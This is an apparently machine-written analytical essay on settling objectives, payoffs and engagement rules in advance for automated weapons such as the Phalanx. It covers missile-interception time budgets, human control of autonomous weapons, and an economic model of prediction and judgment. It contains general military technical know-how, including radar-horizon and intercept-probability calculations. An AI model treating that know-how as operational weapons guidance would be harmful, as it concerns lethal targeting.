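# Fixing goals and payoffs in advance for automated military decisions under time pressure

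## What it means to settle goals and payoffs before a fight

In military decision-making, pre-specification means stating before an operation which outcomes a force wants, how it ranks them, and what its people and machines may do under which conditions. Armed forces have long done some of this through ordinary orders. It matters more with automated weapons, because a machine that must act within seconds can only apply preferences somebody has already given it. Those preferences may be a rule for launching a missile, a value for each target, a limit on expected civilian deaths, or the formula a system is trained to maximise.

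A simple example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm Gatling gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980. It is a ship's last defence against missiles, and Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the Navy, describes such weapons as built to respond faster than people can. A crew can keep the firing decision or switch the gun to an automatic mode, in which its computer picks the threat, fires, and works out whether it has destroyed the target.

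On the afternoon of 25 February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri was off Kuwait, shelling Iraqi positions, when the crew of a British destroyer saw smoke ashore and warned that a missile was probably on its way. The smoke was actually from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material meant to decoy a missile, which came down between the battleship and an American frigate, USS Jarrett. Jarrett's Phalanx gun, already in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of the burst hit Missouri. This account comes from The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, which adds that the Navy reported only superficial damage. Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)* reports four hits and no injuries, but says the burst was fired during a real missile attack before dawn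 the same day.

Several people had made the decision to fire in advance. Engineers had written the program that defines a threat. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, an upgraded version of the gun in automatic control ranks the first six threats it detects at about 10,000 yards and opens fire at 4,000, and people chose those numbers beforehand. A commander had authorised the gun's use to protect the ship, and an operator had switched it to automatic. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on such weapons in 2023, finds human judgment in both the authorisation and the switch to automatic whenever a crew uses the Phalanx this way. On his account, people exercised that judgment earlier, and about incoming threats in general.

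Leaving the Phalanx gun in manual is also a decision made in advance. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark, and 37 sailors died. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the captain, Glenn Brindel, said that he had only a few seconds after a lookout saw the missile, and that the crew was still switching the Phalanx to automatic. According to the chronology in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew put the gun in "standby mode" at about 21:08 and the first missile struck at 21:09. Automatic mode might not have saved the ship. Unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said that the gun was not in full working order, though they knew of no evidence that it could not have fired. Still, the ship's default action, meaning what a person or system does when nobody has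 made a judgment in time, was to hold fire.

### The four parts of a decision

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides any decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. It matches these to the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a military concept that goes back to the US Air Force officer John Boyd. The cycle repeats because each action changes the situation, which must then be observed again. Much of the military interest in speed comes from the belief that the side that completes the cycle faster leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed.

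| Part of the decision | Step of the loop | What it contributes | Aboard USS Jarrett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Observe | Information about the world | Radar returns from the chaff |
| Prediction | Orient | An estimate of what the data leave open | The gun's computer classed the chaff as a threat |
| Judgment | Decide | A ranking of what outcomes are worth | People had settled earlier that the gun should shoot at such threats |
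| Action | Act | A change in the world, or a choice to leave it alone | The gun fired |

"Prediction" here has its statistical sense of filling in missing information, which need not concern the future. Telling chaff from a missile, for example, is a prediction. Judgment is the separate task of deciding what each result would be worth. Goldfarb and Lindsay note that the cycle is only a heuristic and that in real organisations the phases run in parallel, with feedback between them.

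In the Jarrett's case, the prediction was wrong, but even a correct one would not have been enough to decide whether to fire. With a real missile in the air, somebody still had to weigh stopping it against sending a burst of cannon fire towards a battleship two or three miles away. Goldfarb and Lindsay associate targeting errors with this combination of a clearly defined goal and poor data.

They also put the four parts in historical order. Industrial machinery took over much of the action, then digital sensors and networks took over much of the data collection, and machine learning is now taking over prediction. In a 2022 interview with Georgia Tech, Lindsay asked when militaries will automate judgment, the remaining part, or whether some components of it can't be automated at all. Pre-specification postpones his question, because the machine can apply a person's earlier decision about what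 matters.

### Payoffs, objectives and limits

A payoff is the value assigned to the result of an action in a given situation, counting both the harm it does and the harm it avoids. A gun like the Phalanx has four results to value: firing at a missile, firing at something harmless, holding fire against a missile, and holding fire when nothing is coming. If a missed missile can kill dozens of sailors and a stray burst usually falls into empty sea, it makes sense to fire at doubtful tracks. If the same ship is under a civilian air route, the same rule looks reckless because a mistake would do more harm, even though the gun and its radar are unchanged.

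Economists collect such values in a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that a person or a machine can compare them. Goldfarb and Lindsay consider defining this function the supreme act of judgment. They divide its military form into positive objectives, which are the mission's aims, and negative limits, which they identify with rules of engagement. Rules of engagement are orders from a military authority on when, where and against whom force may be used. They typically mark out an area, describe the behaviour that makes someone a target, and reserve some weapons or targets for a higher commander's approval. They can be tighter than the law demands, often for political reasons. For example, a government that wants to keep a neighbour out of a war may forbid its pilots to shoot across a border even where the law would let them.

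The comparison with a utility function is a little loose. A utility function ranks every outcome against every other, while rules of engagement set limits and leave the choices within them to the person holding the weapon. People make those choices using their training, common sense and understanding of the mission. A machine needs a more explicit engagement rule, a machine-readable condition that leads a weapon system to recommend or take a shot. An order may refer to "hostile intent", but a radar measures speed, heading, height and range, so somebody has to decide which readings will count as intent. That decision takes a good deal of judgment, and it may be made by programmers rather than commanders.

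Once such conditions exist, one act of judgment can cover a great many cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this strengthens the incentive to gather decisions at the top of an organisation, since the commander can set the rule once and the machines will follow it. Where cases differ too much for one rule, each new prediction calls for a new judgment, and authority spreads to the people closest to the case. They compare this with medicine. Some diagnoses lead directly to a treatment, so the developer of a diagnostic system could program that treatment in advance. Treatment for diabetes or depression depends too much on the patient for that.

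### Levels of war and the human in the loop

Military writers usually sort decisions into strategic, operational and tactical levels. Strategic decisions concern the political aims of a war and whether to fight it. Operational decisions arrange campaigns and missions to serve those aims, and tactical decisions govern particular engagements. The events off Kuwait involved all three. The coalition governments made a strategic decision to drive Iraq out of the country. Using Missouri's bombardment as part of a feigned amphibious landing was an operational decision, and whether to shoot at the object on Jarrett's radar was a tactical one.

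Time to think generally shrinks from months at the highest levels to seconds at the lowest, so the upper levels make their judgments first and pass them down as objectives and limits. But actions at the lowest levels can also have consequences higher up. Goldfarb and Lindsay recall the "strategic corporal" of Charles Krulak, a US Marine general who argued in 1999 that one junior soldier's act could change the politics of a whole operation. If he was right, a tactical rule includes political judgments even if its author did not intend any.

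Three terms describe the levels of human control over a weapon at the moment of firing. A human in the loop must approve each use of force, a human on the loop can only stop it, and a human out of the loop can do neither. Some weapons can operate at more than one of these levels. A Phalanx crew changes the level by switching modes, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points to weapons that can already operate with full autonomy but that only doctrine and policy keep at a lower level.

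These phrases are popular, but they are not agreed legal categories, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) notes. International forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The U.S. Department of Defense has its own definition in Directive 3000.09, which counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. The 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not mention a human in the loop, and Horowitz says the omission was deliberate.

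He would drop the loop language entirely. He argues that it implies continuous oversight of each engagement, which even conventional weapons do not have, and that it confuses the tactical level with the operational one, where somebody always authorises the mission. His example is a future air-to-air missile with an AI seeker. A commander authorises force, a pilot launches the missile, and after that nobody can call it back. Some radar-guided missiles already work this way. On this view, the human contribution consists of the decisions made before launch.

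Horowitz is defending a policy he helped write, and others want more than a decision made beforehand. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* observes that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. The Senate panel's text would require that operators can supervise a system and can intervene or shut it down. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the new definition should cover the software that selects targets and directs weapons as well as the drone or missile itself. That would make the people who write and configure such software much more central to the question.

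### Older weapons, and what speed changes

Militaries were making such choices in advance long before AI. The people who lay a minefield decide where the mines go and what pressure or magnetic signature will set them off, and the mines may explode long after those people have left. The U.S. Department of Defense excludes mines from Directive 3000.09. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* traces autonomy in weapons back to the ship-launched torpedoes of the First World War. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists systems that have for decades been able to select and engage targets under defined conditions: the Phalanx, the Navy's Aegis combat system, the Army's Patriot air-defence missiles, and loitering munitions such as the Harpy, which circle over an area until they find a target.

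Standing orders to fire are older than mines or automated guns. An officer who tells a sentry to shoot anyone who crosses the wire after dark is delegating in advance, by authorizing force in stated conditions without a further order. Unlike a mine, the sentry can hold fire if the person at the wire turns out to be a child, because the sentry can see that the officer did not have this in mind. An automated gun senses far more than a mine does, but it too can respond only to differences that its designers thought to include.

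Many current systems store the advance decision as a target profile. According to Outlook India's summary, the International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that senses features such as heat, shape, movement or speed and compares them with a profile people set beforehand. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that, as a result, the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

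The central difficulty is that the less time there is at the moment of firing, the earlier somebody has to do the weighing, and the less they know about where friendly forces will be, what lies behind the target, or who is inside the vehicle. The operator who put Jarrett's gun into automatic presumably knew that Missouri was close by, but the engineers who wrote its program years before could not have known. Some choices are also hard to revisit. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that once a military has fielded a system, the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed.

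High target volume and lost communications, like speed, can force people to make judgments before a fight. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that AI-assisted systems helped US Central Command keep up the pace of its operation against Iran in early 2026, when it claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The article also relays a Ukrainian developer's account of ten drones that lost their communications link, then found and attacked targets with onboard AI. In that case, people couldn't decide during the attack because they could no longer reach the drones, not because they were too slow.

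Three questions remain open. The first is whether speed really requires fixing goals and payoffs in advance, or whether much of what people attribute to speed is due to a shortage of staff, a jammed radio or a choice of tactics. The second is whether anyone can state payoffs in advance that still fit when the situation arrives, since the enemy has every reason to make them fit badly. The third is whether it counts as human judgment when a person approves a rule and a machine later applies it to a case that the person never pictured.

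## How much time combat decisions allow

A ship gets very little warning of a sea-skimming missile, because the missile flies a few metres above the water and the curve of the Earth hides it from the ship's radar until it is close. The crew and their machines then have to form a track (a running estimate of where the object is and how fast it is moving), identify the object, decide whether to shoot, and get an interceptor to it. Tracking and interceptor flight take up a fairly predictable part of the time, and a person can have at most the rest.

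### A time budget for one missile

The budget starts at the radar horizon, the greatest distance at which a radar can see an object at a given height. RF Essentials, an engineering reference site, calculates it as √(2 × R × k × h) for the radar plus the same expression for the target. R is the Earth's radius of 6,371 km, h is the height, and k is usually 4/3, which allows for the way the atmosphere bends radar beams slightly towards the ground. The handbook chapter in RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight* makes the same allowance. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, the formula reduces to:

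Radar horizon ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

A radar 20 m above the water can therefore see a missile flying at 5 m from about 27.6 km away.

The remaining numbers are illustrative and do not describe any particular ship. Suppose the ship has to intercept the missile 5 km out, needs 8 seconds to form a track, and has an interceptor that takes 5 seconds to fly those 5 km. The missile covers 22.6 km between the horizon and the interception. At 850 m/s, about two and a half times the speed of sound, that takes just under 27 seconds, which leaves about 14 to identify the missile and decide. At 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, about 62 seconds remain. These figures are quite sensitive to the assumptions:

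| Assumption changed | Time left at 850 m/s | Time left at 300 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 s | 62 s |
| Radar first sees the missile at 18.5 km | 3 s | 32 s |
| First interception at 10 km, after 10 s of interceptor flight | 3 s | 41 s |
| Track forms in 4 s | 18 s | 66 s |
| Radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m | about 4 min | over 12 min |

*Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001), written by engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a self-defence system for the US Navy's carriers and amphibious ships. It puts the horizon at about 18.5 km (10 nautical miles) and has an attacking supersonic missile hit the ship 20 seconds after crossing it. The paper gives 15 seconds as the typical time for a manual decision and concludes that a crew cannot approve each shot. It cites no measurement for the 15 seconds, but even a decision taking half as long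 would leave less than 13 seconds for tracking, launch and flight.

Intercepting a missile at 10 km leaves time for a second attempt. If the first interceptor misses, another fired immediately would meet the missile a little over 5 km out. According to *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020), if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of stopping all of N missiles with M attempts at each is [1 − (1 − p)^M]^N. With p at 0.8 and five missiles, one attempt at each stops them all about 33% of the time, and three attempts at each about 96%. A captain who takes all 14 seconds to make the first decision may therefore lose the chance to fire a second time.

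### Times from the Red Sea

The Houthis, a militia that controls part of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, and US officers have since told journalists how quickly they must respond. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, of a *60 Minutes* broadcast, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper says that a destroyer captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot at an anti-ship ballistic missile, which travels at about five times the speed of sound. The captain of USS Mason says his crew can see one when it is a minute or two away. Tracking and interceptor flight presumably take up most of that minute or two, though neither officer gives a breakdown. Nieberg (2024), in *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, quotes a similar estimate from USS Carney's captain, Jeremy Robertson, who says 9 to 20 seconds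 "from start to finish".

Robertson also says his crew uses those seconds to check whether the missile is inbound, whether the ship's weapons can reach it, and whether any sailors are on deck where a launch could hurt them. These are questions of fact. The crew isn't working out how bad a hit on the ship would be, or whether defending it is worth a missile priced at up to $4 million, because people settled that in advance. This is probably why captains can manage with 15 seconds or less, and their experience suggests that a person can still approve a shot in that time if almost all of the weighing is already done.

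Cruise missiles can leave even less time. The same broadcast describes a US destroyer that used its close-in gun on a Houthi cruise missile a mile away. At 300 m/s, a missile at that distance is just over five seconds from impact. For anti-ship cruise missiles in general, *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a training text for the Navy's fire-control technicians, puts the time from first detection to engagement at less than a minute.

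Small drones leave crews little time mostly because they are detected late, not because they are fast. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* groups drones with ballistic missiles as threats that often give crews only seconds, but it gives no separate figure for either. A drone flying at 40 m/s, for example, needs more than four minutes to cover 10 km, but a crew that notices it only at 1 km has 25 seconds.

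Strikes on moving ground targets have no fixed budget of this kind. The deadline comes when the vehicle reaches cover, drives in among civilians or leaves the sensor's view, which may take seconds or hours. One figure for moving targets at sea comes from Houthi attacks in the Red Sea. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez told *60 Minutes* that his strike group would detect a Houthi surveillance drone and an attack would follow 5 or 10 minutes later, from which his staff deduced that the Houthis were using the drones to refine their aim. That interval includes spotting the ship, passing on its position and launching, and it is unknown how much of it anyone spent deciding. A truck at 15 m/s would travel 4.5 to 9 km in the same time, so an attacker would have to keep updating the truck's position even if approval were instant.

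### Imposed deadlines and chosen tempo

Physics or the enemy's weapon can set a fixed deadline for a decision. A missile arrives whether or not anyone has decided how to respond, so the ship's default action matters a great deal. Once the ship can shoot in time, with room for a second attempt, extra speed adds little. Tempo is the pace at which a force chooses to operate, and no fixed speed is sufficient because its value comes from being faster than the opponent.

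US Central Command's claimed pace of more than 1,000 targets in a day against Iran is an example of tempo. That averages one target every 86 seconds across the whole force, but the average is not a deadline for any particular strike. More staff working in parallel could keep up the same rate while spending longer on each target, but they would not provide more time to respond to a supersonic missile.

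The older engineering arguments for automation rest on imposed deadlines. Ousborne (1993), writing about defence against advanced cruise missiles, considered more automation essential to shorten reaction time, and Prengaman and colleagues based their conclusion on the distance to the horizon and the missile's speed. Recent strategic writing relies more on tempo. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, predicts that differences in the speed and capability of decision-making will be decisive across land, sea, air, space and cyber operations. Evidence for the engineers' argument does not automatically support hers. Having only 14 seconds is a good reason to let a machine fire at supersonic missiles, but it doesn't help decide who should approve a strike on a building, where an hour's delay would not lose the target.

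Some deadlines are partly chosen, though. According to *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001), the Navy's concept for coastal waters places ships within range of anti-ship missiles. Once a ship is there, the crew's deadline depends on physics. But a commander chose to send it there, probably with days to decide, and that choice also affected how much time the crew would have.

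### The case for tempo

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief (2026) argues for speed using the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but as long as a person has to approve the action, the cycle can go no faster than that person. An opponent may not require human approval. If its machines complete a cycle in one second and the other side's approval takes 15, the opponent can act 15 times before the other side acts once.

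This argument can persuade even a government that values human approval highly, because it may fear being the only side that keeps it. The side that drops the approval step first gains the most while its opponent keeps it. If both drop it, they have given up control and neither has gained a lead. The article adds that the step may take time without any benefit, since a reviewer who redoes the machine's work loses the speed advantage and one who does not may add no real check.

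Neither source argues for autonomy in every decision. The Cipher Brief article says people should stay in charge of most decisions. Annett would shift authority between people and machines as the tempo and the risk of escalation change, and she sees human approval as useful for controlling escalation when a decision commits a force to a course of action.

The Cipher Brief article's easiest case is cyber defence, where a mistake puts fewer lives directly at risk. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed use in an attack. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. The tracker projects that later in 2026 the average will fall to one hour, and by 2028 to one minute. AI tools can now write a repair as well as find the flaw, so human review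 may be the step that delays the repair. Someone with a day can still review an urgent patch, and the difficulty is more likely to be a shortage of reviewers when thousands of patches arrive together. Nobody could review even a single patch in one minute. The argument is therefore much stronger if the projections come true, but they are only extrapolations by an industry group.

### Where the time actually goes

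Dropping the approval step helps only as much as that step was causing delay. In *Missile Defense Problem*, Boord and Hoffman give an example in which a radar detects a missile at 56 km, and the missile and the interceptor both fly at the speed of sound. The defence takes 10 seconds to react, and the interceptor then flies for 76 seconds. On these numbers, cutting the reaction time to zero would bring the interception forward by only about 5 seconds, because the interceptor would have further to fly. Tripling the interceptor's speed instead would bring it forward by about 38 seconds.

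Sensing can be slow too. A traditional rotating radar scans each direction only once every several seconds, and the computer needs several scans to establish a reliable track. Prengaman and colleagues describe a way to shorten this delay without changing the crew's role, in which the system hands the target to a fire-control radar that follows it continuously and confirms the track much sooner. Communications add further delay. Bath notes that networks linking ships and aircraft can deliver data late or with gaps, and that the combat system has to reconcile all of it into one picture before anyone can use it.

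Quick decisions can also be wrong. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 jets from the carrier it was escorting, shooting one down and narrowly missing the other. The two aviators in the downed jet ejected and survived. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*, the cruiser's captain mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, and investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". The U.S. Navy attributes the error to too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup from the captain's crew, and poor cohesion across the strike group. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also cites rushed training and failed equipment.

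A machine with the same wrong identification would have fired sooner. Supporters of automation may be right that better software would have recognised the jets, but that better prediction would have helped a human captain just as much. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, warns more generally that AI-enabled systems without disciplined oversight can amplify errors and leave fewer chances to de-escalate.

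Ammunition supply also limits the pace of combat. By the time of the *60 Minutes* broadcast, the Navy had fired about 100 Standard missiles in the Red Sea, some at drones that cost around $10,000. Robertson said that Carney's magazine was limited, and that some targets were predictable enough for his crew to work out how to use the ship's five-inch gun against them. Faster approval might have emptied the magazine sooner.

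On this evidence, the tempo argument is strongest where sensing and acting already take almost no time, as in parts of cyber defence. It is much weaker for an air campaign in which aircraft need hours to fly, refuel and rearm.

### Buying time

The most direct way to gain time is to detect the missile earlier. An aircraft at 3,000 m could in principle see a sea-skimming missile from about 235 km, which would extend the 14 seconds to roughly four minutes if the missile starts from at least that far away and the radar can pick it out. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) recommended airborne radars or networks of short-range sensors against cruise missiles flying over land, for much the same reason. According to Bath, the Navy's SM-6 missile can use data from other ships and aircraft to hit targets beyond its own ship's horizon. Intelligence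 may warn of an attack even earlier, but Bath reports that in 2020 combat systems still made little quantitative use of such warnings.

Crews can also do some of the work before combat. Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025) reports that the crew of the destroyer USS Stockdale adjusted its radar and tactics at least three times in the six to nine hours before the ship went into danger, with help from analysts ashore. This left the captain less to work out in the final seconds, though it did not add any time.

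A ship can avoid anti-ship missiles by staying out of their range, if its mission allows. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, a 2000 report from the US government's audit office, put the range of anti-ship cruise missiles at up to about 185 miles, so a ship further out than that was safe from them. The world's largest container lines kept away from the Houthis by sailing around Africa, which added as much as a month and about a million dollars in fuel costs to each voyage. The Navy could not do the same, because it was there to protect the ships still using a strait 20 miles wide.

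Layered defenses can also reduce the pressure on any single decision. Decoys and jamming may defeat an incoming missile before an interceptor is needed, and a decoy launched by mistake does little harm. Prengaman and colleagues accept mistaken automatic decoy launches a hundred times as often as mistaken automatic missile launches in normal operation. A ship can therefore release decoys on weaker evidence, and so earlier, while the crew still decides whether to launch a missile.

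## When a judgment can be made in advance

A ship's crew can release decoys on weak evidence because somebody worked out beforehand that a wasted decoy does little harm. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) presents an economic model that helps estimate the value of this kind of preparation. Its examples are medical scans and credit-card fraud, and Goldfarb and Lindsay later applied the same ideas to war. The model is still useful for military decisions, partly because it is easy to see which of its assumptions fail in combat.

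### What a ready-made judgment is worth

In the model, a person chooses between two actions. The safe action pays S in every situation. The risky action pays R in some situations and r in others, where R is better than S and r is worse. Before thinking it through, the person knows only that the risky action has a chance v of paying R in any given situation. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the risky action's average payoff, vR + (1 − v)r, is no higher than S, so the safe action is the default.

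Prediction shows the person which situation they are in, and judgment is the work of finding out what the risky action would pay there. That work takes time. In each period of thought the person has a probability λ of reaching an answer, and each period of delay multiplies the eventual payoff by δ, a number below 1. The answer may come in the first period, with probability λ, or in the second, with probability (1 − λ)λ, when the payoff has already shrunk by δ, and so on. The sum of these terms is the effective quality of judgment once delay counts against it:

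λ̂ = λ + (1 − λ)δλ + (1 − λ)²δ²λ + … = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ)

Someone who knows the answer takes the risky action only when it yields R, so their average payoff is vR + (1 − v)S. Judging on the spot yields λ̂ times that amount.

Suppose that R is 10, S is 6, r is 0, and v and λ are both 0.5. The units are arbitrary.

| What the decision-maker has | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Neither recognition nor judgment (the default) | 6 |
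| Recognition of the situation, no judgment | 6 |
| Judgment of two equally likely situations, no recognition | 7 |
| Recognition, then judging on the spot, δ = 0.95 | about 7.6 |
| Recognition, then judging on the spot, δ = 0.5 | about 5.3 |
| Recognition and a judgment already made | 8 |

Perfect recognition adds nothing on its own. A person who knows what the situation is, but not what the risky action would pay in it, expects an average of 5 from that action and takes the safe 6. Judgment without recognition helps a little. Someone who has judged what the risky action pays in both situations, but can't tell which one they face, will take it only if it pays 10 in both. The chance of that is one in four.

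When delay is cheap, having the judgment ready adds only about 0.4 to judging on the spot. When delay is expensive, judging on the spot pays less than the default, so a sensible person doesn't try, and having the judgment ready adds 2. The changeover comes at δ = 2/3. With these numbers, 2 is also the most that preparation can add to any one decision, so a rule that takes great effort to write is worthwhile only if it will apply many times. (In the basic version of the model nobody can store a judgment for later. The payoff of 8 belongs to a later version, in which people have already programmed some of the answers.)

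The discount δ describes missile defence rather poorly, because it reduces the payoff by the same fraction for each period of delay, whereas a captain may lose almost nothing by thinking for ten seconds and everything by thinking for fifteen. Replacing the discount with a hard deadline changes the result. Suppose there is time for one period of thought, and the safe action is still available at the end of it. Half the time the person has an answer, worth 8 on average, and half the time they fall back on the safe action, worth 6. Thinking then has an expected payoff of 7, which beats the default even though the deadline is very short. If the safe action has expired by then, and running out of time yields 0, the expected payoff of thinking is only 4. A short deadline is therefore a much stronger reason to decide in advance when there is nothing safe to fall back on.

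All these figures also assume that the machine never mistakes one situation for another. A simple extension, which is not in the paper, assumes that recognition is right with probability q and that every mistake has a payoff of 0. The advance rule then has an average payoff of 8q, so recognition has to be right at least 75% of the time for the rule to do as well as the default. A payoff of 0 is too high for a mistake such as shooting down an airliner. If each mistake has a payoff of −20, the requirement rises to about 93%, and at −100 it rises to about 98%. Some mistakes lower the requirement because they only lead the machine to take the safe action, which still has a payoff of 6.

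The relevant q is for the mix of situations the weapon meets in combat, which may be quite different from the mix on a test range. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that the performance of trained models falls unpredictably, and without warning, when conditions differ from their training data.

### Frequent, occasional and unrecognisable situations

Agrawal and colleagues also sketch a version, which they describe as speculation, with many possible situations ranked from most to least likely. The most common situations recur, so people learn what to do in them and can program the answer. Less common ones are still recognisable, but nobody has worked out the best action, so a person judges each one when it arises. The machine can't tell the remaining situations apart. Thinking about them isn't worthwhile, and the best anyone can do is apply a default, which a machine can do as well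 as a person.

Suppose that 60% of encounters are common, 25% are occasional and 15% are unrecognisable, with the same payoffs as before. If delay reduces payoffs only slightly (δ = 0.95), the average payoff is about 7.6. If delay reduces them sharply (δ = 0.5), judging the occasional situations on the spot yields less than the default, so people stop doing it and the average falls to 7.2. Writing rules for those situations in advance would raise it to 7.7.

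Speed matters only for the occasional situations in this example, because the common ones didn't need a person and a person couldn't have improved on the default in the unrecognisable ones. The occasional situations are also the hardest to write rules for, because there may be thousands of them and each is unlikely to occur.

The paper compares this with writing a contract. It quotes the economist Jean Tirole, who says that a problem can be foreseeable without anyone having foreseen it. A buyer and a seller both know that the price of oil can rise, but they may not think to allow for it, or may decide that an unlikely event doesn't justify the effort. People who write rules of engagement face the same choice about every unusual case. The paper also cites the economist Herbert Simon, according to whom employers often can't list what an employee should do in every circumstance, so the contract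 settles who has the right to decide. Rules of engagement can do this too, and a captain's general authority to defend the ship works in much the same way.

One conclusion from the model is that the most complex tasks may be easier to automate than moderately complex ones, since a machine can apply a default perfectly well. This depends on the machine knowing when it has failed to recognise something. In the model it always knows, and reports only that it is facing one of the situations it can't tell apart. Real classifiers often put an unfamiliar object into a familiar category, so the machine applies that category's rule instead of the default. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will give confident and wrong answers in another, and neither operators nor current systems reliably notice in real time.

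### How well the model fits war

The assumption that one action is safe fits combat worst of all. When a bank declines a card payment, the cost is modest and fairly predictable. Holding fire does no harm if the track is an airliner, but dozens of people may die if it is a missile, as happened aboard USS Stark. Suppose holding fire is worth 6 if the track is harmless and −50 if it is a missile, and one track in ten is a missile. Holding fire is then worth 0.4 on average. If firing is still worth 5 on average, a captain who can't tell the tracks apart should now shoot, although the sensors are no better than before.

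Agrawal and colleagues note that making the safe action the default is only a simplification, and that their qualitative conclusions don't depend on it. That is fair for the algebra, but in war the default determines who bears the risk when nobody knows what the object is. A default of holding fire puts that risk on the crew, while a default of shooting puts it on whoever is in the aircraft.

The model also has a single decision-maker and situations that arise by chance, and the paper leaves games between several players to later research. An enemy has some control over which situations arise and a strong incentive to choose ones that the rules handle badly. In the example with many situations, an enemy who made half the common encounters unrecognisable would lower the average from 7.6 to 7.0 without destroying anything, and the loss would be larger if the default were not safe. The enemy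 could also disguise an occasional situation as a common one, which would lower q.

It is also harder to judge in advance what to do about events that rarely happen. A bank sees enough fraud to learn how to respond to it. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay observes that AI depends on many opportunities for training, while war is rare and unpredictable. A warship tracks airliners and fishing boats every day, but its crew may never see an anti-ship missile. The situations the crew know best are therefore mostly harmless, and they have to learn about dangerous ones from exercises and simulations. These rest on assumptions about enemy weapons that the enemy can change, an objection the computer scientist David Parnas raised about missile-defence software in 1985.

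Despite these objections, advance judgment remains possible in some fights. Very few harmless things fly at 850 m/s a few metres above the sea, and a crew that has to choose between shooting at such an object and being hit doesn't face a difficult trade-off. The model's conditions hold fairly well in that case, but much less well for a slow aircraft on an ambiguous course.

### Which military tasks qualify

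Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by the amount of data available and by how well people can define the judgment:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Automation advantage, for example logistics and administration | Automation risk, for example targeting error |
| **Difficult judgment** | Human-machine teaming, for example intelligence and planning | Human advantage, for example strategy and command |

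Logistics and administration are good candidates for automation because peacetime bureaucracy has already given them structure. In intelligence and planning, machines can sift large amounts of data, but people have to guide and audit the machines and notice when a change in the mission has made the data irrelevant. Strategy and command combine poor information with controversial aims, so Goldfarb and Lindsay leave them to people.

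Targeting error comes under automation risk because the goal is often quite easy to define while the data are quite hard to obtain. A commander can order a system to destroy mobile missile launchers, and a programmer can express that as a precise instruction. But the system may have only a few blurred images for determining whether a particular truck under a net is a launcher. Goldfarb and Lindsay worry about false positives, in which an autonomous weapon fires on civilians or friendly forces. The clear goal makes this more dangerous because the system can act on a wrong prediction, whereas a difficult judgment would have given the designers a reason to involve a person. In the terms of the earlier calculation, somebody has settled the payoffs, but q may be well below the required level.

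Not all targeting has the same problem. A supersonic missile heading for a ship has a distinctive signature and the right response is clear, so defence against it is closer to the automation advantage category. A strike on a house where a militia commander may be sleeping requires a difficult judgment about the other people inside, and better data would not remove the need for it.

The line between defined and difficult judgments is also less firm than it looks in the table, because people can define almost any judgment by writing down a number. A programmer who has to turn "hostile intent" into speed and heading will produce a clear rule. That moves the task from the bottom row to the top, but judging intent is as hard as it was before. This is probably the easiest way to misuse the table. A better test of whether a judgment is defined is whether experienced commanders, given the same facts,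 would mostly agree on the answer.

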